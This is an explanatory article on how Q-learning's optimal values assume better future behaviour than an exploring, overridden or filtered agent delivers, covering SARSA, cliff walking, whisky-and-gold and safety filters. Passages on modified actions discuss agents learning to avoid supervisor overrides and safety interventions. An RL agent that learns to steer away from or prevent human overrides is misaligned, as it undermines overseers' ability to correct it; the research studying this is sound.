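# When Q-learning assumes better future behaviour than the agent delivers

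## What a Q-value assumes about the future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was introduced by Christopher Watkins in 1989. It learns a score called the Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value is the total reward expected if the agent takes that action now and the best available action at every later step.

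Many agents do not go on to act optimally. An agent may take random actions in order to explore, or a person may override it. Its neural network may be too small to represent the best behaviour, or it may have learned from a fixed set of records in which that behaviour never appears. Its Q-values can then be exactly right for an ideal agent and still lead the actual agent to choose a worse action than it could have.

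### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each time step t the agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 about 90%. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … .

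A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the rule may be random. The policy value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward if the agent starts in state s and follows π. Its companion Q^π(s, a) fixes the first action as a and leaves everything after that to π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E denotes an average over what the environment might do. The optimal values V* and Q* assume instead that every later action is the best one available:

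Q*(s, a) = E[r + γV*(s′)], with V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a).

An agent that knows Q* doesn't need to plan ahead. It can follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q*-value in every state, and its expected return is then V*.

A small task illustrates the two kinds of value. From a hallway, the agent can enter either of two rooms, for no immediate reward. The panel room has ten buttons, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the other nine give nothing. The plain room has one button, which gives a reward of 9. Pressing any button ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The best behaviour in the panel room yields a reward of 10, so entering it has an optimal value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Entering the plain room has an optimal value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

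Now suppose the agent explores with ε-greedy action choice, the most common method. With probability 1−ε it takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random among all the actions, including that one. At ε = 0.2 it presses the rewarded button with probability 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. It therefore receives an average reward of 8.2 in the panel room, and entering that room is worth 7.38. Entering the plain room is still worth 8.1, because it has no wrong button.

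The reward depends on the realised policy, the behaviour that reaches the environment after noise, overrides and other limits. In the hallway task, the greedy policy and the realised policy share the same Q-values and intended actions. They differ only in the random presses, which are enough to make the panel room the worse choice.

### Two updates, one term apart

An agent seldom knows the probabilities of its environment, so it has to estimate values from experience. After each step it has a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It uses the record to move its estimate Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards a target, the reward received plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Such an update is a backup. The Q-learning backup is

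Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The algorithm SARSA takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It waits until the agent has picked its next action a′, and then applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Q-learning values the next state by the highest-valued action there, whether or not the agent goes on to take it, while SARSA uses the action the agent takes.

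In the hallway task, once the button estimates have settled, the Q-learning target for entering the panel room is 9 on every visit. A wrong press gives no reward, which matches the estimate for that button, so the maximum does not change. The SARSA target is 9 when the next press is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Over many visits it averages 0.82 × 9 = 7.38, which is the value of the policy the agent follows.

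*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines an on-policy method as one that learns the value of the policy collecting its data and works to improve that policy. An off-policy method uses data collected under one policy to learn the value of another, called the target policy. SARSA is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Q-learning's optimism comes from its target, the greedy policy, and not from being off-policy, since an off-policy method could also learn the value of a timid or random policy.

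Separating the two policies is useful because a Q-learner can then find the optimal policy even while it acts at random, as long as it explores enough. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, makes this point. The values the agent converges to do not depend on the exploration rate. The standard convergence proof covers the case where the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, keeps updating all of them, and shrinks α at a suitable rate. However, the learned values do not account for the reward the agent loses by exploring.

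### How small shortfalls accumulate

The value gap in a state is V* minus the value of the realised policy. Its size depends on the shortfall of each realised action. The shortfall of action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the value lost by taking a once and behaving optimally afterwards. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

To relate the gap to the shortfalls, take the policy's value in state s as an average over the actions a that π might choose there, and add and subtract Q*(s, a):

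V*(s) − V^π(s) = E_π[ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ] + E_π[ Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ].

The term E_π[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] is the expected shortfall of the current action. In the other term, Q* and Q^π share the same action, and so the same immediate reward and the same probabilities for the next state. The reward cancels, which leaves γE_π[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)], the discounted value gap one step later. The same split applies to that gap, and to the one after it. After n rounds the unexplained remainder is γ^n times some value gap, and it vanishes as n grows, provided that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The result is

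V*(s) − V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ], summing from t = 0.

The hallway task confirms the arithmetic. An agent that acts ε-greedily on Q* with ε = 0.2 enters the plain room by accident with probability 0.1. The shortfall there is 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the value gap. The agent reaches the panel room with probability 0.9, and its average shortfall there is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8. Weighted by that probability and discounted by one step, this adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.458. The value gap in the hallway is therefore 1.548, nearly all of it from the panel room.

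The identity is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted version with a similar cancelling sum. Choosing the optimal policy as the reference in that version gives the formula above.

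Shortfalls are never negative, so a good choice later cannot offset an earlier bad one. The average is over the states that the agent's own policy visits, so a slightly poor action in a state it visits constantly can add a lot to the value gap, while a terrible action adds nothing if the agent never reaches that state. If the expected shortfall is δ at every step, the value gap is δ/(1−γ). Suppose each step offers one best action and one that is worse by 1, and the agent explores with ε = 0.1. It takes the worse action 5% of the time, so δ is 0.05. The value gap is then 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99. For undiscounted tasks that last a fixed number of steps H, *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), by He, Zhou and Gu, derives the corresponding sum, which is Hδ when the expected shortfall is δ at every step.

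The formula is the same whether a poor action comes from exploration, an override or a weak network, because each affects it only through the realised action a_t. Errors in the Q-values enter the same way, and *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the identity to bound the resulting loss. Suppose an agent acts greedily on estimates that lie within δ of Q*. It chooses an inferior action only if it overestimates that action, underestimates the best one, or both. Each error is at most δ, so the true shortfall is at most 2δ per step. The long-run loss is therefore at most 2δ/(1−γ), which is 10 for δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. An agent whose errors rarely change its choices will lose much less.

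Theorists also add up the value gaps over all training episodes and call the sum the regret. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the expected regret of Q-learning as the sum of the shortfalls along the paths the agent takes.

### When the gap changes the choice

The assumption about the future does harm when it leads the agent to pick one action although another has a higher value under the realised policy. A large value gap is not enough to show that this has happened, because an agent with a fixed handicap may fall far short of V* and still have no better option than the one Q* recommends.

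The condition has an exact form. Write G(s, a) for the discounted value gap that the agent can expect after taking action a, that is, γE[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]. Then Q^π(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − G(s, a). If Q* puts action a above action b, the realised policy reverses the order exactly when

G(s, a) − G(s, b) > Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b).

If the gap is the same after both actions, it doesn't change their ranking, however large it is. The ranking reverses only if the agent's imperfections lose it more value after the action Q* prefers than after the other, and the difference exceeds the advantage Q* gives the preferred action. When a and b are the best and second-best actions under Q*, that advantage is the action gap. In the hallway the action gap is 0.9. The ranking flips once ε exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. At ε = 0.2, the expected gap is 1.62 in the panel room and zero in the plain room. An agent that explores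 at this rate but aims for the plain room earns 8.03 on average, while one that follows a correct Q* and aims for the panel room earns 7.45.

Poole and Mackworth show the same thing in a small grid of states. Their agent starts in state s0, where the optimal action is to go up. That route leads towards state s2, where they say exploration is very dangerous. The table gives the learned values of going up and going right from s0.

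| Method and exploration rate | Up | Right | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, any rate | 23.28 | 19.48 | up |
| SARSA, 10% | 13.95 | 13.04 | up |
| SARSA, 20% | 7.90 | 9.27 | right |

Under Q*, the action gap is 3.80 in favour of going up over going right. With 20% exploration, the value of going up falls by 15.38 and the value of going right by 10.21. These losses differ by 5.17, which is more than the action gap, so going right becomes the better action. With 10% exploration, the losses are 9.33 and 6.44, and their difference of 2.89 is too small to reverse the order. Some of the danger in s2 is visible in Q*, where one action has a value of 26.86 and another 16.9, so randomly taking the second instead of the first loses about 10.

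The SARSA rows in the table give the value of SARSA's own policy, which has already adapted to its exploration. They do not give the reward of an agent that follows Q-learning's choices but sometimes explores. The grid is a teaching example, so it shows that reversals happen at ordinary exploration rates, but not how common they are. The best-known illustration, a grid walk along the edge of a cliff, has the same structure.

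Small action gaps are the easiest to overturn, and they are also hard to learn. He, Zhou and Gu study tasks whose rewards and transitions have a linear form. They prove that for any learning algorithm, there is such a task on which the expected regret is at least proportional to one over the smallest nonzero shortfall.

These problems don't arise for an agent that can follow the greedy policy for Q*. Its shortfalls are all zero, so V^π equals V* and no reversal occurs. Exploration during training does no lasting harm if mistakes made then do little damage and the agent stops exploring once it is in use. *On-Policy Learning* therefore suggests Q-learning for an agent that learns offline and then acts without exploring, and SARSA for one that keeps exploring in the world.

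### Optimism that survives perfect knowledge

Q* is optimistic about the agent's future behaviour, and more accurate estimates do not change this. In the hallway task, every Q*-value is exact, yet the exploring agent still enters the wrong room. In reinforcement learning, "optimism" also refers to two other things, both of which concern the estimates.

Overestimation is a statistical error. When Q-learning takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, it tends to select one whose noise is positive. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as a Q-value above the true value of the greedy policy. The usual remedy, double Q-learning, selects the action with one set of estimates and scores it with another.

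Deliberate optimism can encourage exploration. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant of Q-learning that adds a bonus to keep each estimate above the optimal value with high probability. The bonus draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried. In most such methods, the optimism shrinks over time, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

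## When the chosen action is not the one carried out

An action can change between the moment the agent picks it and the moment it reaches the environment. Exploration deliberately replaces the chosen action with a random one now and then. A worn motor, a safety program or a human supervisor can also change it. Q-learning still scores each action as if the agent will carry out the best action at every later step.

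### Walking along a cliff

The standard demonstration is cliff walking, which Sutton and Barto use to compare Q-learning with SARSA in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018). The agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between those corners are the cliff (*QnRL*, 2026). Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

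The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves. The route along the top row takes 17. Moves always succeed, so an agent that makes no mistakes can walk the edge without risk, and that route is optimal under Q*. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks a random action one time in ten, and a quarter of those actions are steps down, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten cells above the cliff. The chance of a fall over the whole edge is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, ignoring the extra moves that other random actions cause.

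Sutton and Barto found that, at this exploration rate, Q-learning settles on the edge route and keeps falling off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward per episode during training, although only Q-learning learns the optimal values.

A rough calculation gives the size of the difference. An agent that falls on 22% of its attempts falls about 0.29 times for each time it reaches the goal, and each fall loses 100 points and wastes about six moves.

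| Route | Moves | Expected falls per episode | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 0.29 | −44 |
| One row higher | 15 | 0.006 | −16 |
| Top row | 17 | almost none | −17 |

One row above the edge, the agent falls only if it takes two random steps down without climbing back in between, so that route does about as well as the top row. The table leaves out moves wasted on random steps and the chance of a random step to the right from the start, which leads into the cliff. Including both brings the return to about −50 for the edge and −22 for the top row.

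The preference for the edge is easy to overturn because the action gap there is small. Moving up a row takes two extra moves, one up and one down, so under Q* the edge is only 2 points better. A fall lowers the return by about 106 points, so the higher row is better once the agent averages more than 2/106, or about 0.019, falls per episode. With ten dangerous cells, an exploration rate of about 0.75% produces that many falls.

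The value gap is largest beside the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) shows this by comparing the values of a completely random policy with those of the optimal one, in a version of the grid where the goal gives 50 points and a fall ends the episode. Every cell has a high value under the optimal policy, but under the random policy the cells beside the cliff have low values even if they are close to the goal, because the agent so often falls from there.

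Further learning can reduce Q-learning's reward. Van Seijen and colleagues (2009), whose cliff-walking measurements Sutton and Barto reprint, varied the learning rate α and averaged the return over the first 100 episodes. Q-learning did best at a rate somewhat below 1, although they had expected α = 1 to be best because the environment has no random noise to average out. They attribute this to Q-learning's early policies keeping a little away from the cliff, while later updates move the route closer to the edge. A slower learner therefore spends more of its first 100 episodes on the safer routes.

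If ε falls gradually to zero, both methods end up on the edge route. For SARSA, the guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state while its policy becomes greedy. Q-learning already has the right values for an agent that does not explore, so its agent stops falling once exploration ends. SARSA has to change its route, so if exploration and learning stopped at the same moment, its agent would keep taking the detour although it no longer needed to.

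### Whisky and gold

The agent on the cliff explores equally often everywhere, but in the whisky-and-gold environment, one of the agent's actions makes its later behaviour more random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced this environment as one of a set of small tests for safety problems. The agent walks through a grid towards a gold coin, which gives 50 points and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the way gives 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9 when the agent moves onto it. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

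With an exploration rate of 0.9 and four possible moves, the agent makes its intended move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and each of the others with probability 0.225. In a corridor, it therefore gets only 0.1 cells closer to the gold per step on average. If the gold is five cells away, the walk takes about 50 steps, ignoring the 100-step limit, and the step penalties cancel the gold's reward. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the walk takes about six steps. Drinking the whisky reduces the agent's return from about 44 points to about 5.

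Under Q*, drinking is 5 points better than not drinking, because an agent that always moved as intended would still reach the gold in five steps. The agent observes whether it has drunk the whisky, but this does not help Q-learning, because the best action after drinking is still to walk straight towards the gold, and the backup uses the value of that action.

Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. They trained one version with the usual Q-learning update and another with a SARSA update. They ran each version for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The SARSA version learned to avoid the whisky and earned more reward than Rainbow DQN, which drank it.

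The result depends on Leike and colleagues' decision to use one-step returns in these experiments instead of Rainbow's usual multi-step returns. They report that with three-step returns the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, because a longer target includes rewards that the agent collected while moving at random. They mention this in their description of the settings and give no separate results for it. Still, the agent that drank the whisky was a reduced version of Rainbow, and the standard version might well have passed.

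Leike and colleagues put the difference between the two copies down to Q-learning being off-policy and SARSA on-policy.

### A model of modified actions

This explanation relied on the wrong distinction. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to cover actions that change before they take effect. The resulting modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s if the agent's policy is π.

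The policy π that the agent supplies is the virtual policy. The behaviour that reaches the environment is the empirical policy, written π̇, which is another name for the realised policy:

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s).

Once the agent has drunk the whisky, P_A gives each move 0.1 times its probability under π, plus 0.225. When a rule forbids certain actions, P_A sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others to sum to one. P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as on the agent's choice in the current state, so the model also covers a supervisor who examines the agent's network before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt list hardware defects, exploration noise and compressing a policy to fit limited hardware as further cases.

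The Bellman optimality equation defines Q* as Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]. The reward and the transition probabilities describe what happens once action a has reached the environment. The maximum covers the actions in the next state as if the agent could carry out any of them. P_A does not appear in the equation, so Q* is the same whatever the modification.

If an agent intends to go right but stumbles left, Q-learning uses the result to update its estimate for going left and leaves its estimate for going right unchanged. Stumbling therefore changes how often Q-learning updates each estimate, but not the value that the estimate approaches.

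Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state and action converges to Q* despite the modification, as long as the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. In an ordinary decision process, ε-greedy exploration is the usual way to ensure this. It may fail here because a modification can block an action completely, so that the action is never carried out, however often the agent chooses it.

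### The successor action decides

SARSA's backup uses a successor action a′, which is an action in the next state. If something modifies the agent's actions, a′ can be defined in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy π, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment received. Without a modification, both are ordinary SARSA.

Langlois and Everitt analyse Q-learning and both versions of SARSA as cases of one update. The target is always r + γQ(s′, a′), and only the rule for choosing a′ differs. If this rule converges during learning, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and a consistent set of values exists for the final rule, then the estimates converge to those values. Each is the value of taking an action now and choosing every later action by the final rule.

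In Q-learning, a′ is the highest-valued action. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from π, and once π becomes greedy, that is also the highest-valued action, so both algorithms converge to Q*. In Empirical Sarsa, a′ is the action carried out after any modification. In the corridor with the gold five cells away, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would value the position just after drinking at 45 points, while Empirical Sarsa would value it at about zero.

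To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt used a smaller whisky-and-gold grid, where agents learn more easily. Uniformly random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they also biased the random moves away from the gold. They ran each algorithm 15 times for 100 million steps.

| Algorithm | Successor action in the backup | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest-valued action | yes |
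| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one the environment received | no |
| Evolution strategies | none, as there is no backup | no |

Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy, without estimating Q-values, and move towards those that earned more total reward. Any reward lost because the chosen actions were modified lowers that total.

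Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in the sense that its successor action comes from the agent's current policy, yet it drinks the whisky just as Q-learning does. It could also be called off-policy, because its data come from the empirical policy while it learns the value of the virtual one. When actions are modified, the label depends on which policy one means, but the successor action predicts the agent's behaviour under either label.

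The experiment shows that, given the same modification, the algorithms respond as the theory predicts. It can't show how often modifications in real systems would reverse an agent's choice, because the researchers designed the random moves to do harm.

Empirical Sarsa is not a complete solution either. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways for an agent to avoid a harmful modification. It can steer towards states where the modification does less damage, or it can choose actions in its current state that are less subject to modification. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid the more damaging states, but it chooses its current action as if that action were certain to take effect.

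Suppose a machine has a fast setting worth 10 and a slow setting worth 6, but a fault replaces the fast setting with a useless one nine times in ten. Choosing the fast setting is then worth only 1 on average. Empirical Sarsa still chooses it, because its estimate comes from the occasions when the fast setting took effect. Evolution strategies would favour the slow setting, since policies that choose it earn more. Uniform exploration noise does not cause this error, because it affects every choice in a state equally.

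Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable values to converge to. Suppose a supervisor overrides the agent only in whichever of two rooms its policy currently prefers. That room then loses value, the policy switches to the other room, and the supervisor starts overriding the agent there instead. Evolution strategies search directly for the policy with the highest reward, but they don't use the structure of states and transitions, which tends to make the search much harder.

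In some applications it is better for an agent to ignore overrides, because it then has no incentive to prevent them.

### Which action the agent records

So far, the agent has learned from the action that took effect. If it instead recorded the action it chose, the modification would become part of the environment's ordinary dynamics, as Langlois and Everitt point out, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

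Suppose the random presses in the hallway task come from a faulty control panel, and the agent itself makes no random choices. If the agent records the button that went down, its estimate for the rewarded button is 10, and entering the panel room appears to be worth 9. If it records the button it chose, the estimate settles at 8.2, because choosing the rewarded button succeeds 82% of the time. Entering the panel room is then worth 7.38, and Q-learning correctly prefers the plain room, which is worth 8.1. Its maximum covers only what the agent can choose, and the value of each choice already accounts for the chance that a different button goes down.

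Programmers can make this decision without noticing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a typical Q-learning program, which picks an action, passes it to the environment and updates the estimate for the action it picked. If the environment's code overrides that action, the program updates the estimate for the chosen action using the consequences of a different one. Leike and colleagues ran into this problem in another of their grids, where the environment sometimes overwrites the agent's move. They had to change their Rainbow code to update on the move that took effect.

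Some versions of the cliff grid build the random movement into the environment. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), every sideways move in the row above the cliff has a 20% chance of sliding the agent over the edge. An agent would complete ten such moves without falling only about 11% of the time, and the middle lane has the highest expected reward. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) makes the chance of slipping depend on the weather. Its transition probabilities average over the possible slips, and in icy conditions they often make a detour through the upper rows the better route.

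In these grids, Q* accounts for the slips, so an agent that follows it takes the detour when its expected return is higher. A slide on ice and a random exploratory step can put the agent in the same cell. Q-learning includes the slide's effect in the value of the chosen action because the slide is part of the environment, but it treats the exploratory step as a different action.

Langlois and Everitt note that recording the chosen action works only if the modification depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy, changing the policy in one state can change the consequences of a choice in another, which fixed transition probabilities cannot describe.

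The method also works poorly with the agent's own exploration. An ε-greedy agent that always recorded its preferred action would never update its estimates for other actions, so it would need another way to test them. If the designer knows how the noise works, the agent can also account for the noise directly when it plans.

### Training with a safety filter

In robotics, designers often add a safety filter, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Whether the agent should learn from the proposed or the executed action depends largely on whether the filter will stay in place after training.

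*FAITH* (2026) treats the filter as part of the dynamics while updating the policy, so the policy adapts to the interventions. The filter stays in place after training, so the agent can safely rely on its corrections.

The same approach would mislead an agent that later has to act without the filter. In the cliff grid, for example, a filter might turn every step towards the cliff into a step to the right. Going down and going right would then lead to the same cell for the same reward, so an agent that records its proposals would value them equally. If it breaks ties at random, half of its choices between them would send it over the cliff once the filter is gone.

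*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) calls this problem action aliasing, a term from Markgraf and colleagues (2025). It warns that the agent can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter corrected their consequences. Its agents must act without a filter, so they learn to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those whose estimated value is higher than usual for the state.

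*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a related difficulty. When a filter switches to a fixed fallback action, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

Learning from executed actions creates a different problem, because the filter keeps unsafe actions out of the data and the agent never finds out what they lead to. A Q-learning backup takes the maximum over all actions, including the unsafe ones, so it can rely on an estimate that no experience has corrected. To avoid this, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* uses implicit Q-learning, which never takes a maximum over arbitrary proposed actions.

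*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead passes the successor action through the filter. Its program stores both the proposed and the executed action and uses the executed one to update the value estimate. For the target, it draws a new proposal from the agent's current policy, filters it and looks up the value of the result. As in Empirical Sarsa, the successor action is one that the environment could receive. The program doesn't have to wait for the agent's next step because it can run the filter itself. It also penalises unsafe proposals to reduce the agent's reliance on the filter during training.

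*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policy on the proposed action, but subtracts the distance between the proposed and executed actions from the reward. In the imagined cliff grid, this penalty would break the tie between going down and going right, because only the step down triggers a correction. The system also records the executed action and uses it to learn a model of the environment, because that model has to predict what each action does when it is carried out.

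## When the goal can always be reached later

An agent that keeps postponing a goal it could reach at any time can fall far short of V*, even if every action takes effect as chosen and nothing in the environment can harm it.

### Wait or go

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Going gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the agent where it was, so its optimal value is the discounted value of facing the same choice again:

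Q*(go) = 1 and Q*(wait) = γV* = γ.

With γ = 1, waiting and going both have an optimal value of 1, because an agent that waits once and then goes still receives the whole reward. A greedy agent can therefore take either action. If it always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it never collects the reward. Its policy is then worth 0, although V* is 1 and all its Q-values are exact.

The tie arises because delaying a reward doesn't change an undiscounted sum. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the order of rewards affects a policy's value when γ < 1, but not when γ = 1.

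With γ = 0.99, going now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.99, so a greedy agent with exact values goes immediately. The action gap is only 0.01, but an agent that always waits loses the whole reward. Each wait has a shortfall of 0.01, and the discounted sum of these shortfalls over an endless future is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that overestimates waiting by slightly more than 0.01 will therefore always wait and earn nothing.

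Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trace this problem to how Q* values an inferior action. In their example, an agent can repeatedly eat cake, which gives an immediate reward but has a 50% chance of moving it permanently to a bad state. Q* gives the value of eating one slice and abstaining ever after, but a greedy agent with slightly wrong estimates repeats its mistake whenever it returns to the same state. If eating one slice lowers the expected return by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, eating at every opportunity lowers it by about 0.02. In the wait-or-go task, always waiting lowers the return by 100 times as much as waiting once, because waiting always brings the agent back to the same choice.

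### How long a bad estimate lasts

Suppose a Q-learner starts with an estimate of 1.5 for waiting and 1 for going, and does not explore. It waits, because 1.5 is the higher value. The target for that wait is γ times the highest value in the next state, which is again the estimate for waiting. The backup therefore becomes

Q(wait) ← [1 − α(1 − γ)] Q(wait).

The agent goes only once this estimate has fallen below 1.

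| Discount factor γ | Learning rate α | Multiplier per wait | Waits before the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 406 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 4,055 |
| 1 | any | 1 | never stops waiting |

At γ = 1, exploration does not correct the estimate either. When the agent randomly chooses to go, the episode ends and confirms that going is worth 1, but the target for waiting is still 1.5. The Bellman equation for waiting is now Q(wait) = max(Q(wait), 1), which any value of 1 or more satisfies, so more data will not move the estimate from 1.5 to the correct value of 1.

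### The value of an agent that delays

Valuing the agent's own policy gives a very different picture. If the agent goes with probability p at each step, then V^π = p + (1 − p)γV^π, and so

V^π = p / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

Going is still worth 1, while waiting is worth γV^π. With γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

| Chance of going at each step | V^π | Value of waiting | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
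| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An ε-greedy agent that prefers waiting and explores with ε = 0.02 goes 1% of the time. Under its own policy, the action gap is about 0.50, fifty times the gap under Q*, so a small estimation error no longer hides the advantage of going. SARSA estimates values under the agent's own policy. The gap shrinks again as the agent learns to go more often, but by then the agent loses less by delaying.

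At γ = 1, an agent with any positive chance of going will eventually go, so V^π is 1 and the action gap is zero. Only a policy that never goes has a value of 0. The undiscounted objective implies this because a delay that ends does not reduce the return.

### Conserving and equalising policies

The identity from the opening section, which expresses the value gap as a sum of shortfalls, fails at γ = 1 for the agent that waits forever. Every wait has a shortfall of zero, yet the value gap is 1. The derivation relied on γ^n shrinking the remainder to zero, and without discounting the remainder may not shrink.

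Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits the missing condition to Dubins and Savage and to Hordijk (1974). An action is conserving in a state if its shortfall there is zero, and a conserving (or "thrifty") policy takes only such actions. For tasks without discounting or negative rewards, a policy is equalising if the expected optimal value still ahead after n steps, E_π[V*(s_n)], approaches zero as n grows.

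Both conditions follow from adding up the shortfalls over the first n steps. Each shortfall is V*(s_t) minus the expected reward and the expected V* of the next state. In the sum, the intermediate values cancel:

V*(s_0) − E_π[r_0 + … + r_{n−1}] = E_π[total shortfall in n steps] + E_π[V*(s_n)].

As n grows, the left side approaches the value gap. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the gap is zero only if both vanish. The agent that always waits is conserving but not equalising, because at every step it can still reach a reward of 1. An agent that immediately took a worthless exit would be equalising but not conserving.

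With γ below 1, the last term always vanishes, so every policy is equalising and choosing the highest Q*-value in each state is enough.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, apply the test to problems such as guiding an aircraft to its destination without a collision. Here V* is the highest achievable probability of success, and a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalising. If an aircraft could circle safely forever, each lap would preserve its full chance of landing, but it would never land. To ensure that value-maximising actions form an optimal policy, Chatterjee and colleagues assume that every policy reaches either the target or the unsafe region in finite time, which excludes endless circling. Similarly, *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping*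 (2008) analyses games in which every control strategy is equalising, so a thrifty one is optimal.

An undiscounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes, citing a theorem in Puterman's textbook. For countably many states, *On Stationary Strategies in Countable State Total Reward Markov Decision Processes* proves that a nearly optimal policy with fixed choices exists if every state whose value is zero or negative has a conserving action. But Q* alone may not be enough to distinguish such a policy from one that stalls.

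### Regions the agent never has to leave

An agent can stall even without a "wait" action. If it can walk back and forth between two rooms without penalty, pacing between them has the same effect. The general structure is an end component, a set of states and actions in which an agent using only those actions never leaves the set and can travel from any state in it to any other. Other actions may lead out, but the agent need not take them.

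End components matter most in reachability problems, where the only objective is to reach a target eventually. A policy's value is its probability of reaching the target, with no discount for delay. Chang and Bansal (2026) present a version of Q-learning for these problems in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*. Their convergence proof assumes that the states where the episode is still running contain no end components. They note that if there is one, a policy that is greedy for Q* may cycle forever and have a value of 0.

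An end component can also leave the learned values permanently wrong. Suppose going reaches the target half the time and otherwise ends the episode in failure. As in Chang and Bansal's algorithm, all estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is one divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action. If the first attempt to go succeeds, the estimate for going becomes 1. If the agent waits at the start of the next episode, the estimate for waiting also becomes 1, because its target is the larger of the two estimates. Further attempts to go bring the estimate for going down towards 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays at 1 because it is now the larger one. A greedy agent then waits forever and never reaches the target, although V* is 0.5.

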